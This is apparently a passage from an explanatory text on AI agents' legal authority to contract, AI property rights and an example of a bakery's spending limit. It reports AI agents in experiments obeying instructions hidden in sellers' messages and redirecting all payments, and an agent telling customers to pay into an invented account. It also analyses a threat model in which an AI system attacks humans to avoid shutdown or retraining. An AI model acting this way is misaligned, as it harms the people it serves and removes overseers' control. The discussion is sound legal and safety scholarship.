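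A signed mandate is better evidence of authority than a stored password, which shows only that the program could log in. But it can't show that the signer understood the conditions or was entitled to spend the money. Blycha and colleagues also point out that current technical standards in general can establish that a program had technical authorization to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. They propose a legal registry for AI agents, so they have an interest in this gap.

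Experiments give some idea of how well AI agents use such authority. In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The business began with 1,000 dollars and ended with less than 800. Claude turned down 100 dollars for a pack of soft drinks that cost 15 dollars online, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told them to pay into an account it had made up.

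A second phase with newer models went better commercially but produced a legal mistake. An employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The program responded enthusiastically until somebody pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans trading in onion futures. The program could have sent a message accepting the offer, but the message might well not have created a binding contract.

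In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which 100 AI agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses such as restaurants and home-repair firms. Each customer's agent received a request, searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for one of their offers. The customers' agents favoured the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering a better product. When businesses hid instructions in their messages, agents built on some models sent all their payments to those businesses, while agents built on other models resisted.

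Neither experiment measures what happens in real commerce. The shop's customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to outwit the shop's agent, and the simulated market involved no real money. Both experiments also used models from 2025, so their error rates probably don't describe current systems. The experiments do show that a program can stay within its spending limit and still make a contract its user would not have wanted, for example by paying the first seller to answer.

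### Contract and property rights for AI systems

In all these cases somebody else owned the money. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let some future AI systems make contracts for themselves, hold property and sue people who harm them. Their reason is that this would make people safer. They don't claim that the systems would be conscious or deserve rights for their own sake.

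It concerns capable systems with lasting goals that conflict with human ones. People would have reason to switch such a system off or retrain it, and it would have reason to prevent this by disabling them first. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the first figure in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI system's.

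| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system doesn't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it does attack, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case. The same is true of the AI system, so both attack and each gets 1.

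Trade can make peace worth more than a surprise attack. Suppose that each year of peaceful trade gives each side a further gain of 1, and both expect at least three such years. Mutual peace is then worth at least 6 to each, compared with 5 from a surprise attack. Such trade needs contracts, because a system that works now for payment later must be able to enforce the debt. It also needs property rights, because a payment is worthless if people can take it back. Small, repeated deals help because each side risks little at a time and can stop trading with a partner who cheats.

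These rights consist largely of normative powers and immunities. An AI system with the power to contract could give a customer a claim against it and acquire a claim to be paid. Its ownership of property would include an immunity, because its maker could no longer end that ownership at will. In a later paper, *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Goldstein and Salib add the economic argument that a system allowed to keep its earnings has more reason to work productively than one that owns nothing.

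Even with the invented numbers, trade doesn't remove the danger of attack. If one side expects the other to attack, its best reply is still to attack, which yields 1 instead of 0. The rights make peace stable once both sides expect it, but they don't create that expectation. Three years of trade would also not be enough to restrain a much more capable AI system that could gain 20 by attacking. Trade might even raise a system's expected gain from an attack, because a system that earned money for years could use it to buy computers and hire people.

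The argument also applies little to a program that books hotels today, unless the program has lasting goals of its own that later payment would serve. Giving such a program property might instead benefit its makers. A company could have a program that owns only 50 dollars sign every risky contract, leaving customers to sue the program. Legislators could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, but then people who deal with the program would be relying on the insurer.

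It can also be hard to work out who owes the debt, because people can copy, change or delete a program. If one copy borrows money, it isn't obvious whether the others must repay it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, refers to recent work on how to count AI systems when assigning liability. The law solves a milder version of this problem for corporations by using registers, names and officers who answer for the company. A register of AI systems might do something similar, provided that somebody controls the copying.

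A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and inanimate objects, and a 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood. An AI system in those states can't own the money it earns or be a party to a contract in its own right. The statutes don't change section 14, so a program there can still make a contract for its user. Because a legislature can repeal such a ban as easily as it passed it, the existence of these statutes gives little support to any view of what the law should be.

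Kolt thinks AI agents will come to use legal institutions in practice even while they lack legal personhood. In his example, the founder of a new company leaves its work to several AI agents. One of them buys market data, and might seek a refund or sue if the seller doesn't deliver. If the agent is legally just a tool, the contract and any claim against the seller belong to the company rather than the agent, even if only the agent has read the contract.

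### A higher spending limit

Suppose a bakery uses an AI purchasing agent that has the passwords for its suppliers' websites and the details of a card with a 10,000-dollar limit. On Monday the owner instructs the agent in writing that it may place orders of up to 500 dollars without asking her. On Tuesday she changes the figure to 5,000. The passwords and the card stay the same, and no software enforces her figure, so the agent can order a 3,000-dollar mixer on either day.

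Whether her message changed anyone's rights depends on what the supplier knew and whether the law treats the program as a tool or as something like a legal agent.

| Status of the program | Does the supplier know Monday's limit? | Does an order for the mixer bind the bakery on Monday? | And on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | No | Normally yes | Yes |
| Tool | Yes | Probably not, because the supplier should realize that the owner did not expect it | Yes |
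| Legal agent | No | Yes, if the owner's conduct gave the program apparent authority | Yes, through actual authority |
| Legal agent | Yes | No | Yes, through actual authority |

In the second and fourth rows, the owner's message replaced the bakery's immunity against a 3,000-dollar order with a liability. In the fourth row, it also gave the program a new power. A score that counted only the deliveries the program could cause would be the same on both days, but one that counted binding contracts would rise.

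The first row is more surprising. If the program is a tool and the supplier has never heard of the limit, the order binds the bakery on both days, and the message changes nothing between the bakery and the supplier. Raising the limit is then much like turning up a thermostat. The program will probably buy more expensive things after Tuesday, because it reads the new limit and usually keeps to it, but nobody outside the bakery has gained or lost a right. Calling the limit the program's "authority" wrongly suggests that legal power was transferred.

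The message may still affect the rights and duties of people and companies, because the program's instructions help determine what they owe. If the bakery's office manager has a duty to cancel orders above the limit, she has to cancel Monday's order for the mixer but not Tuesday's. If the program's supplier has promised that the program will stay within spending limits, the bakery has a complaint against the supplier about Monday's order but not about Tuesday's.

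A signed mandate would change the case if suppliers' computers rejected any order above the amount the owner had signed for. The program could not then have bought the mixer on Monday, and raising the limit would have changed its abilities as well as the bakery's rights, as the app did for the car that unlocked only for authorized drivers. Without such a check, an accountant reviewing the bakery's records in December would find two identical orders from the same program with the same card, and he would have to read the owner's messages to find out which one she had authorized.
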